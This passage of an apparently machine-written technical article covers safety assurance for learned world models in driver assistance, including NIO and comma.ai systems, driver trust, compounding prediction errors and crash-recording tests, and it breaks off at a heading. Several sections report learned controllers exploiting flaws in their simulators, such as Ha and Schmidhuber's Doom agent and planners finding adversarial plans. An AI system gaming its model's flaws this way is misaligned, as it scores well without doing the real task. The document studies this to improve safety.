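# Safety assurance of learned world models in driver assistance systems

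## What a world model does in a driver assistance system

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will unfold, given what the sensors have recorded so far and what the car is about to do. Some makers of driver assistance systems now use these networks, either in the car or in the data centres where engineers train and test its software. Safety assurance means establishing, with evidence that other people can check, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In driver assistance, the driver's job is to catch the system's mistakes, and how well they do it depends partly on how the system has behaved before, so safety assurance has to cover the driver as well as the system.

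### Level 2 and the supervising driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes, while the human driver must supervise all the time and remains responsible. At Level 3 the car has to recognise when it cannot go on and ask the driver to take over. A Level 2 driver can count on no such request, and has to see unprompted that the car is heading for trouble and act while there is still time. (UN Regulation 171 governs these systems in Europe and elsewhere, under the name of driver control assistance systems.)

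The American company comma.ai sells a device that owners install in ordinary cars to run openpilot, a Level 2 system. The company warns drivers that they must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing either pedal or the cancel button, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report. The device also has a driver monitoring system, which uses a camera to check for distraction and fatigue.

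The driver sees the road, feels the car move and can glance at a screen, but cannot see what the software predicts will happen unless the maker chooses to display it.

### One cycle of prediction

Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, define a world model by its inputs and outputs: it takes the current observation together with a condition, and predicts observations over a short time ahead. In driving, the condition that matters most is the planned action of the ego vehicle, the car that carries the system. Write $o_t$ for what the sensors record at time $t$ (camera images, say, or distances from lidar, a laser scanner) and $a_t$ for the steering, acceleration or braking at that moment. A world model with learned parameters $\theta$ is then a conditional probability distribution over the next $H$ observations:

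$$p_\theta(o_{t+1},\dots,o_{t+H} \mid o_{\le t},\; a_{<t},\; a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1})$$

Each sample from this distribution is one imagined future. For the same street scene, the cyclist ahead may turn left in one sample and ride straight on in another. Because the distribution is conditioned on the planned actions, the model can also predict different outcomes for braking now and for keeping going. An ordinary traffic forecast cannot distinguish between these two cases because it does not take the ego vehicle's actions into account.

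Sensors never record everything that matters, such as the person standing behind a van. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, therefore include a latent state $s_t$, a compact summary of the situation that the network infers from the history $h_t$ of observations and actions:

$$s_t \sim q_\theta(s_t \mid h_t)$$

The network then uses this state and the action $a_t$ to predict the next state, the next observation and a reward $r_t$, a number that rates how well things are going. Most of the idea is old, and Zidan and colleagues trace it to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which a module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

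Now take a car on a narrow street, coming up behind a parked van while another car approaches from ahead. A system that plans with a world model goes through these steps again and again as it drives:

1. The network compresses the latest camera frames into the latent state.
2. The software proposes several sequences of actions: hold speed and pass the van, slow down and wait, stop.
3. For each sequence the world model predicts the next state, takes that prediction as its new starting point, predicts the state after it, and so on up to the horizon $H$.
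4. A scoring function rates each imagined future for collisions, progress, comfort and traffic rules.
5. The car carries out the first moment of the best-rated sequence, drops the rest, and starts over with fresh frames.

In symbols, the software looks for

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \; \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\!\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} r_{t+k}\right]$$

and the expectation runs over imagined futures, not real ones. If the pedestrian behind the van appears in none of them, passing at full speed gets a good score.

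An imagined future can differ from what happens in ways that nobody need care about, like the colour of a distant lorry. A misprediction is a difference that matters for safety. In a missed hazard, a real danger is absent from the imagined future. In a false hazard, the imagined future contains a danger that does not exist, and the car may brake hard for a shadow. (Both terms need some care with a probabilistic model. A network that gives the cyclist a small chance of swerving has made no error just because she didn't swerve. The error lies in giving a real danger far too little weight, or an unreal one far too much.)

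Driver assistance systems missed dangers long before they used world models, and stopped vehicles are a well-known example. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that US regulators opened an investigation of openpilot in September 2026 after five crashes that killed three people. Some of those cars may have run modified versions of the software, and the regulators have not attributed the crashes to a world model.

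### Choosing, training and testing

A world model has two uses besides the planning cycle above. Engineers can train the driving software inside futures the model predicts, or test finished software in them before release. A misprediction affects the driver through a different chain of events in each of the three uses.

A world model can help choose manoeuvres in the car. In July 2024, the Chinese carmaker NIO announced the NIO World Model, which it said can simulate 216 possible scenarios in 100 milliseconds to find the best decision (NIO, 2024). A car at 100 km/h travels just under three metres in that time. NIO did not explain in the announcement how the model picks its scenarios. If they were independent draws from the distribution above, a danger with a one-in-a-hundred chance would be absent from all 216 about 11 percent of the time, and a one-in-a-thousand danger about 81 percent of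 the time.

The first version of NIO's world model, NWM, reached drivers in May 2025, initially for 400,000 cars on an older NIO platform, according to CnEVPost's *Nio NWM*. A version for over 460,000 vehicles followed in January 2026. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that it added closed-loop reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward in which the software's actions change the situations that follow. On 18 June 2026, NIO sent a further version to more than 700,000 users at once (NIO, 2026). Some of their cars were four years old, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Nio rolls out NWM assisted-driving update to more than 700,000 cars*.

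The June version also changed the network's output. Earlier versions produced a trajectory, a planned path that other software turned into steering and pedal commands. The new version outputs the commands directly, which NIO says cuts delay. ChinaEVHome's *Inside NIO's Smart Driving Turnaround* quotes a NIO product manager as saying that fallback safeguards based on trajectories remain compatible with this, since a series of commands also implies a path. That seems right, but the change adds a step for the safeguard. To inspect the path before the car follows it, a separate check must first work out that path from the commands.

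Despite the product's name, it is unclear how much predicting NIO's world model does in the car. Shortly before the first version launched, ChinaEVHome's *Can NIO’s World Model Compete with Tesla and Li Auto?* described the foundation version as a training model, not the one in the vehicles. NIO's July 2026 statement also lists the world model as one layer of a training framework, alongside supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples with known answers) and closed-loop reinforcement learning. The 2024 announcement, however, placed the world model inside the driving architecture, where it was to make decisions directly from raw sensor data. *NIO unveils NWM 3.0, NOMI Intelligence 4.0 at NIO IN 2026* (Monika, 2026) reports NIO's claim that the newest version, 3.0, needs only one thirty-sixth as much onboard computing as before for one of its main operations, so some network descended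 from the world model does run in the car.

It is unclear from NIO's statements whether that network compares imagined futures while the car drives, as the figure of 216 implies, or maps camera images to pedal commands after learning from imagined futures in a data centre. The difference matters to an assessor because engineers can log futures imagined during driving and check them against what happened next. If the network only maps images to commands, there may be no explicit prediction to check.

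comma.ai's case is much easier to read, because the company published the details. Its release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, describe two steps. Engineers first trained a simulator with two billion parameters on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, which is nearly five years of continuous driving. They then trained a much smaller network, the driving policy, on data from its interactions with that simulator. The small network goes into the car and the world model stays behind.

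The simulator is fast enough for training but far too slow to compare manoeuvres in a tenth of a second. It generates five frames for each second of imagined driving, refines each frame in 15 steps, and produces about 12 frames a second on one graphics processor, so a single seven-second future takes about three seconds. It also uses one second of footage from after the stretch it simulates to help infer which actions lead there, and a car on the road has no such footage.

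comma.ai made the change because its older, hand-coded simulator could show the policy only small deviations in speed, and the resulting software did not reliably hold a sensible pace on the highway. Policies also learned to exploit flaws in the old simulator instead of learning to drive. The company argues that a policy smaller than its simulator will not find such shortcuts; the release notes offer no test of that. They do contain a detail that bears on supervision. The lane lines and road edges that openpilot displays come from a separate network, and the driving policy does not use them. A driver who sees crisp lane lines on the screen has learned very little about what the policy will do next.

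Version 3.0 of NIO's world model, which the company unveiled on 25 November 2026 and plans to submit for regulatory filing from December, predicts the future in two ways. IT之家's *蔚来世界模型NWM 3.0发布* (2026) describes one part that renders each future frame as an image of about 8.3 million pixels, and another that predicts a compact description of the scene without rendering an image. NIO says the second part is about 100 times faster per step. The compact predictions suit training, which needs a very large number of them. The rendered images also serve for testing, because software that takes camera images as input needs images to react to.

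Training and testing may well use the same network. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) distinguishes the two uses by function rather than architecture. A world model for training serves one driving policy, while a world model for simulation can be reused to evaluate policies, generate data and explore what would have happened under other circumstances. Waymo (2026) has built a simulation model for its driverless cars. It generates matching camera and lidar data, and engineers can change a scene with a plain-language prompt to test the software on rare events. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, built an early, related model called GAIA-1, which predicts the scene in compressed form and then renders it as video. NIO does part of its testing in customers' cars, where idle processors run simulations and search for difficult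 cases. The company reports that this provides more than 40 million kilometres of validation a month.

| Use | Where the world model runs | Effect of a missed hazard | Effect of a false hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a manoeuvre | In the car, as it drives | The car holds its course towards a real danger | The car brakes or swerves for nothing |
| Training the driving software | In a data centre, before release | The software gets no practice with that danger | The software learns to brake where it should not |
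| Testing the driving software | Mostly in a data centre, before release | Unsafe software passes the test | Engineers reject or retune sound software |

A misprediction in the car affects one drive. A systematic error in training can put the same fault into every car that receives the update, and with 700,000 cars updating together, many drivers would encounter it in the same week. Errors in testing do not directly affect driving, but they cause other faults to go undetected and make engineers overconfident.

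### What the driver makes of it

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, and it doesn't always follow trust. A tired commuter, for example, may leave the system on without thinking much of it. Trust calibration is the match between how far a driver trusts a system and how reliable the system is. Overtrust is more trust than the system's reliability warrants, and undertrust is less.

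Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had already named the corresponding behaviour in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, for instance by no longer checking what it does. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, which they said false alarms often cause. Lee and See added that trust should also follow differences in capability between situations, so that a driver who relaxes a little on an empty motorway pays closer attention again beside a row of parked vans.

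Drivers get uneven evidence for making such distinctions. They feel the car brake needlessly every time, but nobody in the car may notice a missed hazard if the child stops at the kerb or the oncoming driver gives way. On this reasoning, drivers should come to undertrust a system that produces many false hazards and overtrust a smooth one that misses real ones. Only experiments with drivers can test this prediction.

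Software updates make it even harder for drivers to calibrate their trust. NIO's drivers received substantially new software in May 2025, January 2026 and June 2026, and trust formed on one version may not suit the next. CnEVPost reported that NIO drivers covered more than 200 million kilometres with the system in February 2026, 81.5 percent more than in January. Drivers clearly relied on the system more, but the figures do not show whether that reliance was justified. The increase may reflect better software, excessive trust or the long journeys of the Lunar New Year holiday, which fell in that month.

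### From prediction to outcome

The evidence on safety therefore has to cover five linked stages: the prediction, the manoeuvre or display that follows from it, the driver's trust, the driver's response, and the outcome on the road. Nobody appears to have traced even one world model error through all five. The company documents on NIO and openpilot concern driver assistance and show where predictions enter the first two stages, but not how often those predictions are wrong. Waymo's simulator is for driverless cars, so it can provide evidence on the first two stages and the outcome, but not on driver supervision.

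For a missed hazard in a car that plans with a world model, one can write the risk as a product. Let $M$ be the missed hazard, $W$ a wrong manoeuvre that results from it, $F$ the driver's failure to correct the manoeuvre in time, and $C$ a crash:

$$P(M, W, F, C) = P(M)\; P(W \mid M)\; P(F \mid M, W)\; P(C \mid M, W, F)$$

Multiplying factors taken from different studies can give the wrong risk, because the driver's factor, $P(F \mid M, W)$, depends on trust, and so on every earlier drive with the same system. Suppose a better world model halves the rate of missed hazards, but drivers come to trust the car more, look away more, and become twice as likely to fail to step in when it misses one. If the other two factors stay the same, the risk of a crash does not change.

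## Theory: how prediction errors grow and lead to wrong manoeuvres

This section covers the first two of those five stages, the prediction and the manoeuvre. A network that predicts well on average can still lead a car into the wrong manoeuvre in four ways. Small errors compound, the search for a good plan favours plans the model gets wrong, the model averages distinct futures together, and it predicts that other road users will give way because the ego vehicle plans to go. The mathematics is the same for Level 2 and driverless cars because it does not include a driver. The experiments below used video games, robot simulators, and simulated or recorded traffic, and none tested a driver assistance system on the road.

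### Small errors compound

In the planning cycle, the world model takes each prediction as the starting point for the next, so an error in the first step becomes part of the input to the second. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) contains a short proof of how far this can go. Let $f$ be the true dynamics, which turn a state $s$ and an action $a$ into the next state, and let $\hat f$ be the learned version. The one-step error $\varepsilon$ is the most by which $\hat f$ misses $f$ anywhere along the way. The sensitivity $L$, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant, limits how far one step of reality can drive two nearby states apart:

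$$\|f(s,a) - f(s',a)\| \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

Write $e_k$ for the gap between the imagined and the real state after $k$ steps. Both start from the same state, so $e_0 = 0$. For the next step,

$$e_{k+1} = \|\hat f(\hat s_k,a_k) - f(s_k,a_k)\| \le \underbrace{\|\hat f(\hat s_k,a_k) - f(\hat s_k,a_k)\|}_{\le\, \varepsilon} + \underbrace{\|f(\hat s_k,a_k) - f(s_k,a_k)\|}_{\le\, L e_k}$$

The first term is the new error and the second is the old error carried forward. So $e_1 \le \varepsilon$, $e_2 \le \varepsilon + L\varepsilon$, and after $H$ steps

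$$e_H \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

If $L = 1$, the sum is simply $H\varepsilon$.

Suppose the model misplaces an oncoming car by at most 5 centimetres per step and predicts 30 steps ahead, or three seconds at ten steps a second. With $L = 1$, the error can reach 1.5 metres. With $L = 1.1$, it can reach 8.2 metres, nearly two car lengths. With $L = 0.9$, it stays under half a metre however many steps the model predicts. A more accurate network has limited benefit at $L = 1.1$. Halving the one-step error halves the bound, but predicting about seven more steps brings it back to 8.2 metres.

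In traffic, $L$ depends on the situation. A driver who follows another car at a steady distance corrects small deviations, which keeps $L$ below 1. When two cars reach a junction together, a difference of a tenth of a second may decide which goes first, and the cars' positions in the two possible outcomes soon differ by many metres. The same network's predictions can therefore be reliable on a motorway but nearly useless three seconds ahead at a junction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists branching futures and sharp discontinuities among the causes of brittle long predictions.

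Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of the bound for models that predict probabilities. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. Their bound contains the same sum, but $L$ can be the smaller of reality's sensitivity and the model's. The bound is tight for deterministic linear systems. Elsewhere the real error may be much smaller, because errors in different directions partly cancel. They propose limiting the network's sensitivity during training, but at the junction, where traffic really is sensitive, a network too smooth to reproduce that sensitivity will make larger one-step errors.

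The simulation lemma, an older result, measures errors in probability rather than distance. If the model gets no event's probability wrong by more than $\varepsilon_m$ at each step, the chance that the imagined future has diverged from the real one after $k$ steps is at most $k\varepsilon_m$. With $\varepsilon_m$ at 1 percent, that is up to 30 percent after 30 steps. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, the expected number of steps spent in a wrong future is at most $\varepsilon_m H(H+1)/2$, or 4.65 out of 30. The error in a plan's total score can therefore grow with the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes this growth mainly to training an unconstrained network to minimise prediction loss. The lemma needs no smoothness assumption and never gives exponential growth, but it can count a 10-centimetre error in a lorry's predicted position as heavily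 as predicting the lorry in the wrong lane.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, added a second source of error. A world model learns from data that somebody or something collected by driving in a certain way, and new software drives differently. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ measure how far the new driving policy $\pi$ departs from the old one. Then the policy's real total reward $\eta$ and its total $\hat\eta$ in the model satisfy

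$$\eta[\pi] \ge \hat\eta[\pi] - \left[\frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4\, r_{\max}\,\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count less, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the horizon. Under a refined version of this bound, the best choice is never to use the model. Janner and colleagues considered that too pessimistic. They measured how fast a model's error grew as the policy changed, and found that it grew more slowly in models with more training data. When they used that estimate instead of the worst case, short predictions became the best choice under the bound. To limit the error, they start many short imagined futures from recorded real states, instead of a few long ones, and use several networks together (an ensemble).

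Shortening the prediction horizon works when training driving software, but a planner in the car has less freedom to do so. A car braking from 100 km/h at 7 metres per second squared needs four seconds to stop, so a planner that predicts only two seconds ahead cannot determine whether the car will stop in time. New camera frames restart the prediction in every cycle, but they don't reduce the error in the last second of each prediction.

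Other remedies change how the network predicts. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) proposes a network that predicts the result of several actions at once. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) predicts the end point directly, which gives a tighter error bound whenever the error of that single prediction is smaller than the sum of the errors accumulated step by step. A driving planner would also need the points in between, since an end point alone doesn't show a collision on the way. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) keeps the long step-by-step predictions and makes them workable with an ensemble of 100 networks and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concludes that such measures are useful but none eliminates the problem.

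As prediction errors compound, a world model may wrongly place an oncoming car in the ego vehicle's lane, creating a false hazard, or wrongly place it outside the lane, missing a real one. Compounding can also cause errors in the software that judges the imagined futures. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) point out in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* that compounding errors make imagined images drift away from the data a safety check was trained on, which distorts its risk estimates.

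### The search favours plans the model gets wrong

Errors acquire a direction once software picks the plan with the best score. Take five dangerous manoeuvres, and suppose each has an independent 10 percent chance of looking safe in the model. The chance that at least one of them looks safe is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

With 50 dangerous candidates, the probability that at least one goes undetected is 99.5 percent. The planner will not always choose an undetected dangerous plan, but such a plan often scores well because passing the parked van at full speed makes more progress than waiting behind it.

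Independent false hazards rarely stop the car, because the planner needs only one safe manoeuvre that looks safe. If five safe manoeuvres each have an independent 10 percent chance of looking dangerous, all five look dangerous only once in 100,000 cases. A search over many plans therefore filters out independent false hazards but not missed hazards. The resulting errors tend strongly to be missed hazards, and they can occur even in a car that hardly ever brakes unnecessarily.

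Real errors are rarely independent. If the model fails to predict the pedestrian behind the van, it fails for all the candidate plans together. If errors are perfectly correlated, the chance that at least one of the five dangerous plans looks safe falls from 41 percent to 10 percent. But in that 10 percent of cases all five look safe, which would happen only once in 100,000 cases if errors were independent. Most real cases lie in between. If a common blind spot accounts for half of each plan's 10 percent chance of wrongly looking safe, and independent errors account for the rest, at least one dangerous plan looks safe 27.5 percent of the time.

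Correlation also makes errors last longer. An independent error may vanish in the next planning cycle, a tenth of a second later, whereas a shared one persists until the scene changes. Further networks trained on the same data are likely to share it too. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) argues that one cause of shared errors is a training set in which nearly every risky encounter ends safely.

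Decision analysts know a milder form of the problem as the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that an analyst who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average, because the analyst has probably overestimated that option. For equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors, the expected disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about 2 with thirty, according to the forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. The effect shrinks as the true values lie further apart, which Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) confirmed with new numbers. The curse therefore matters most when passing and waiting are nearly equal in value, and hardly matters on an empty road, where one plan is clearly best. Smith and Winkler recommend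 adjusting each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for less reliable estimates.

The best-known demonstration uses the shooting game Doom. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to predict a scene in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the network's predictions to survive for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. In some early runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing, or put out fireballs as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game.

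Their remedy was to make the imagined game more random, with a setting called temperature, so that no trick would work reliably:

| Temperature | Average survival in the imagined game (time steps) | Average survival in the real game (time steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Controllers with near-perfect scores inside the world model survived slightly fewer steps in the real game than a policy of random moves, which survived 210. The controller that did best in the real game had a mediocre score inside the world model, so choosing by that score would have selected the worst controller.

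The experiment also bears on comma.ai's argument that a driving policy smaller than its simulator will not find shortcuts. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had 1,088 parameters and the network that predicted the game had about 1.7 million, and the controller found the shortcuts anyway. (It could read the internal state of the predicting network, which made flaws easier to reach, so the comparison isn't exact.)

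Newer world models have the same weakness. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studied a common planning method that draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws new ones around those, and repeats this 30 times. In one task, a simulated agent had to get through a door into another room, and the researchers executed the current plan after every round. Success peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds and fell to 39 percent after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 60 rounds, success was down to 28 percent. In 7 of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

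In the door task, the cause was that the stored positions in the training data moved half as far as the agent did in the images, so the model underestimated how far each action would move the agent. The model's error on held-out data looked normal. But the flaw led the planner to choose actions that were too large, and the model's predicted cost separated good plans from bad ones no better than chance.

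Tian and colleagues propose a round-trip check. A small network infers from the predicted states which actions would connect them, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. This raised success in the door task from 39 to 76 percent, compared with 61 percent for an ensemble, but brought no significant gain where the planner already had few such failures. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) addresses the same weakness by adding the planner's own trajectories to the model's training data.

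Replanning hid most of the problem in the door task. With a shorter search and a second plan, the unmodified planner reached 88 percent, and the check added only one percentage point. Replanning lets a robot recover from ending up on the wrong side of a wall, but it often can't help a car that has already pulled out in front of a lorry. The results from navigation and robot tasks therefore probably understate the harm a single bad plan can do on the road.

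### Averages of distinct futures

A car in the middle of three lanes is about to change lanes, and it is equally likely to go left or right. Put the lanes 3.5 metres apart, so that its future sideways position $y$ is either $-3.5$ or $+3.5$. A network that has to output a single position $c$, and that engineers train to minimise the squared error, will output the mean:

$$\frac{d}{dc}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-c)^2\big] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \mathbb{E}[y] = 0$$

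The network therefore predicts that the car stays in the middle, although this will not happen. Training favours this prediction because its average squared error is 12.25, compared with 24.5 for a prediction of either real outcome.

This single average produces both kinds of misprediction. If the ego vehicle is in the left lane, the prediction misses a hazard, because it shows the road ahead as free when there is an even chance that the other car will move in. If the ego vehicle plans to use the middle lane, it may brake for a predicted obstacle that will no longer be there.

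A planner needs the average score over the possible futures, $\mathbb{E}[r(s)]$, but if it is given only the average future, it computes the score of that future, $r(\mathbb{E}[s])$. The two can differ greatly when one of the possible futures is a collision, and when the danger is rare, the planner tends to miss it. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has a 10 percent chance of stepping three metres into the road. The pedestrian's average position is then 30 centimetres into the road, so a car passing one metre from the kerb seems to have room.

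Tian and colleagues found the same problem in their robot tasks. Many sequences of five actions lead from one state to the same next state, and a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their mean. More parameters and longer training barely helped, because the two states do not determine which sequence was taken.

The usual remedy is to let the network output several distinct possibilities, each with a probability. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2018) splits the prediction by who goes first, so that "they yield" and "they pass" remain separate futures. Ha and Schmidhuber similarly used a mixture of distributions because a monster either shoots or does not. World models that draw whole futures at random, like those in the planning cycle above, also avoid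 averaging in principle.

Models that sample possible futures can also fail by omitting a possibility altogether. At a temperature of 0.10, Ha and Schmidhuber's model never switched to the future in which monsters fire, whatever the controller did. The controller therefore survived for 2,086 steps in the model without having learned to dodge anything. Each imagined future was plausible on its own, but none contained the danger. A driver assistance system with this fault would miss the hazard, and sampling more futures from the same network would not reveal it.

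### Why other drivers seem to yield

A planner needs to know how other road users will react to the ego vehicle. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) trained a network on recordings to answer the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" The network learns what other road users did when the recorded car took action X. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that what the network learns answers a different question, and that the difference is dangerous.

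Some invented numbers show why. Say that at a busy roundabout the other driver gives way in 30 percent of encounters. The recorded drivers watch for signs of this, and pull out in 90 percent of the cases where the other gives way but in only 2 percent of the others. Among the recordings in which they pulled out, the other driver gave way in

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.02} \approx 95\%$$

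of cases. Software that learns this figure will conclude that pulling out makes others yield. The truth is mostly the reverse: drivers pulled out because the other was yielding. If the car pulls out whatever the other driver does, and the other driver doesn't react, the figure is still 30 percent. (Other drivers do react once they see a car coming out, so the real figure lies higher, but they react late.)

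Statisticians distinguish between observing an action and intervening to set it. For the ego vehicle's trajectory $x_r$ and the other driver's trajectory $x_h$, the recordings give $p(x_h \mid x_r)$, but the planner needs $p(x_h \mid do(x_r))$, the distribution of $x_h$ when the car follows $x_r$ whatever the other driver does. The two distributions differ whenever the recorded driver's actions depended on the other driver's behaviour, as they nearly always do in traffic.

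Tang and colleagues simulated two cars approaching the same point, each 15 metres away, with the human-driven car at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5. The human would arrive first and has the right of way, but the robot car plans to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second. In the prediction conditioned on that plan, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot car carries out the plan in repeated simulations, the human sometimes doesn't yield, and otherwise starts braking much later than predicted. This happens because the conditional prediction describes a driver who knows the robot car's plan in advance, while real drivers see only what the car has done so far.

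Tang and colleagues then looked for this flaw in Trajectron++, a published network that predicts the paths of road users, using recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving data. They split the ego vehicle's six-second future into three two-second parts and computed how much each part contributed to predictions about the first two seconds. The second and third parts should contribute nothing, since nobody can react to what hasn't happened yet. By one measure of position error, each contributed about a third as much as the first part, though the contributions varied widely between scenes. After they removed the connection that gave the network the whole plan at once, the contributions of the second and third parts fell to almost zero.

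Models with this flaw can score better on ordinary accuracy tests. Knowledge of the ego vehicle's real future improved one standard accuracy measure by 13.4 percent with the faulty channel open and by only 4.8 percent with it closed, so a developer who compared the two would have kept the faulty version. Tang and colleagues propose that designers let only the earlier part of a plan influence each predicted moment, that benchmarks exclude models that fail the test described above, and that a separate detector flag plans unlike any in the training data.

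World models are open to the same error, because they too take the planned actions as input. In a network that generates a whole video clip at once from the complete plan, a late action can influence early frames. Predicting step by step from only the actions so far prevents this, but doesn't fully remove the error. If a recorded driver pulled out after another driver gave a nod that the cameras missed, the recorded action still carries information about the other driver that a planned action would not. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) applies the point to visibility, noting that a model may learn that poor visibility goes together with collisions, but assurance requires knowing how safety changes when visibility itself gets worse.

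Some planning methods are optimistic in a related way, because they choose the other driver's response along with the car's own action. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. One action leads to a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and another to 6 or 4. The second is better both on average (5 against 0) and in the worst case, but a search for the best combination of action and outcome picks the first because 10 is the highest predicted reward. To avoid this, the researchers train separate networks for the car's behaviour and the world's response, then choose the behaviour whose worst predicted outcome is best. This method outperformed the optimistic ones in simulated driving, but a single false hazard among the predicted outcomes can make it reject a sound plan.

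Both errors lead mainly to missed hazards, because other road users appear more accommodating than they are. Confusing observation with intervention could also produce false hazards, although Tang and colleagues do not discuss this. Recorded drivers brake hard mostly when something is wrong, so the world model may predict a hazard simply because the plan is to brake hard. The cautious plan would then look more dangerous than it is, and the planner would be more likely to keep going.

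### When a misprediction changes the manoeuvre

A misprediction leads to a wrong manoeuvre only if it changes which plan comes out on top. Let $R_d$ and $R_s$ be the true scores of a dangerous and a safe plan, and $e_d$ and $e_s$ the model's errors in scoring them. The planner prefers the dangerous plan when

$$e_d - e_s > R_s - R_d$$

An error that raises both plans' scores equally does not change which plan the system chooses, and neither does a small error when the safe plan scores far better. So $P(W \mid M)$, the chance that a missed hazard leads to a wrong manoeuvre, can be well below 1.

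*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) offers some evidence on how prediction errors affect the plans of self-driving networks. The study decoded the predicted paths of surrounding vehicles from each network's internal activity, altered them, and observed the effect on the plan. Correcting a wrong prediction could make an unsafe plan safer. In other scenes, the plan stayed roughly right despite imperfect predictions.

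We cannot tell from theory how often prediction errors grow and lead to wrong manoeuvres on real roads. The 41 percent follows from an assumed 10 percent, and the 8.2 metres from an assumed sensitivity of 1.1. The true values cannot be derived from a theorem, and they will differ between junctions and motorways and change with each software update. Tang and colleagues expect the error they describe to appear only in highly interactive scenes, which make up a small proportion of traffic, so an average over millions of kilometres of mostly uneventful driving could fail to reveal it.

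## Tests of world models against recorded driving

Because a recording shows how a scene continued, researchers can stop it at any moment, give a world model the image from that moment and the path the ego vehicle then took, and compare the future it predicts with what the camera recorded next. Such tests measure missed and false hazards, and a few also cover the second stage, the choice of manoeuvre. Some researchers use a simulator instead, because a recording cannot show what would have followed a different action. All the models tested below are research models, mostly built for self-driving cars.

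### A hundred accidents

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports the test that bears most directly on missed hazards. The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings in which the ego vehicle crashes and started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received the current camera image and the ego vehicle's actual path, but no information about how other road users would move. It then generated one 25-frame video, about four seconds long.

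The researchers compared two openly released world models, Vista and GEM, with their own, the neutral world model. Starting half a second before impact, Vista predicted the collision in 9 percent of the scenes, GEM in 12 percent and the neutral world model in 86 percent. Vista and GEM did even worse from earlier starting points. A car at 50 km/h covers seven metres in half a second, so it was hardly reasonable to predict a safe outcome by then. With 100 scenes, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 5 to 16 percent for Vista and 78 to 91 percent for the neutral world model, so chance does not explain the gap.

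Each model generated only one future per scene, so the test cannot show whether Vista is unable to generate most of these crashes or generates them too rarely. If Vista gave every crash a 9 percent chance, 25 samples of a scene would include at least one crash about 90 percent of the time, and a planner could find the danger by sampling more. More samples would not help if Vista gave 91 of the crashes no chance.

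### How the crash disappears

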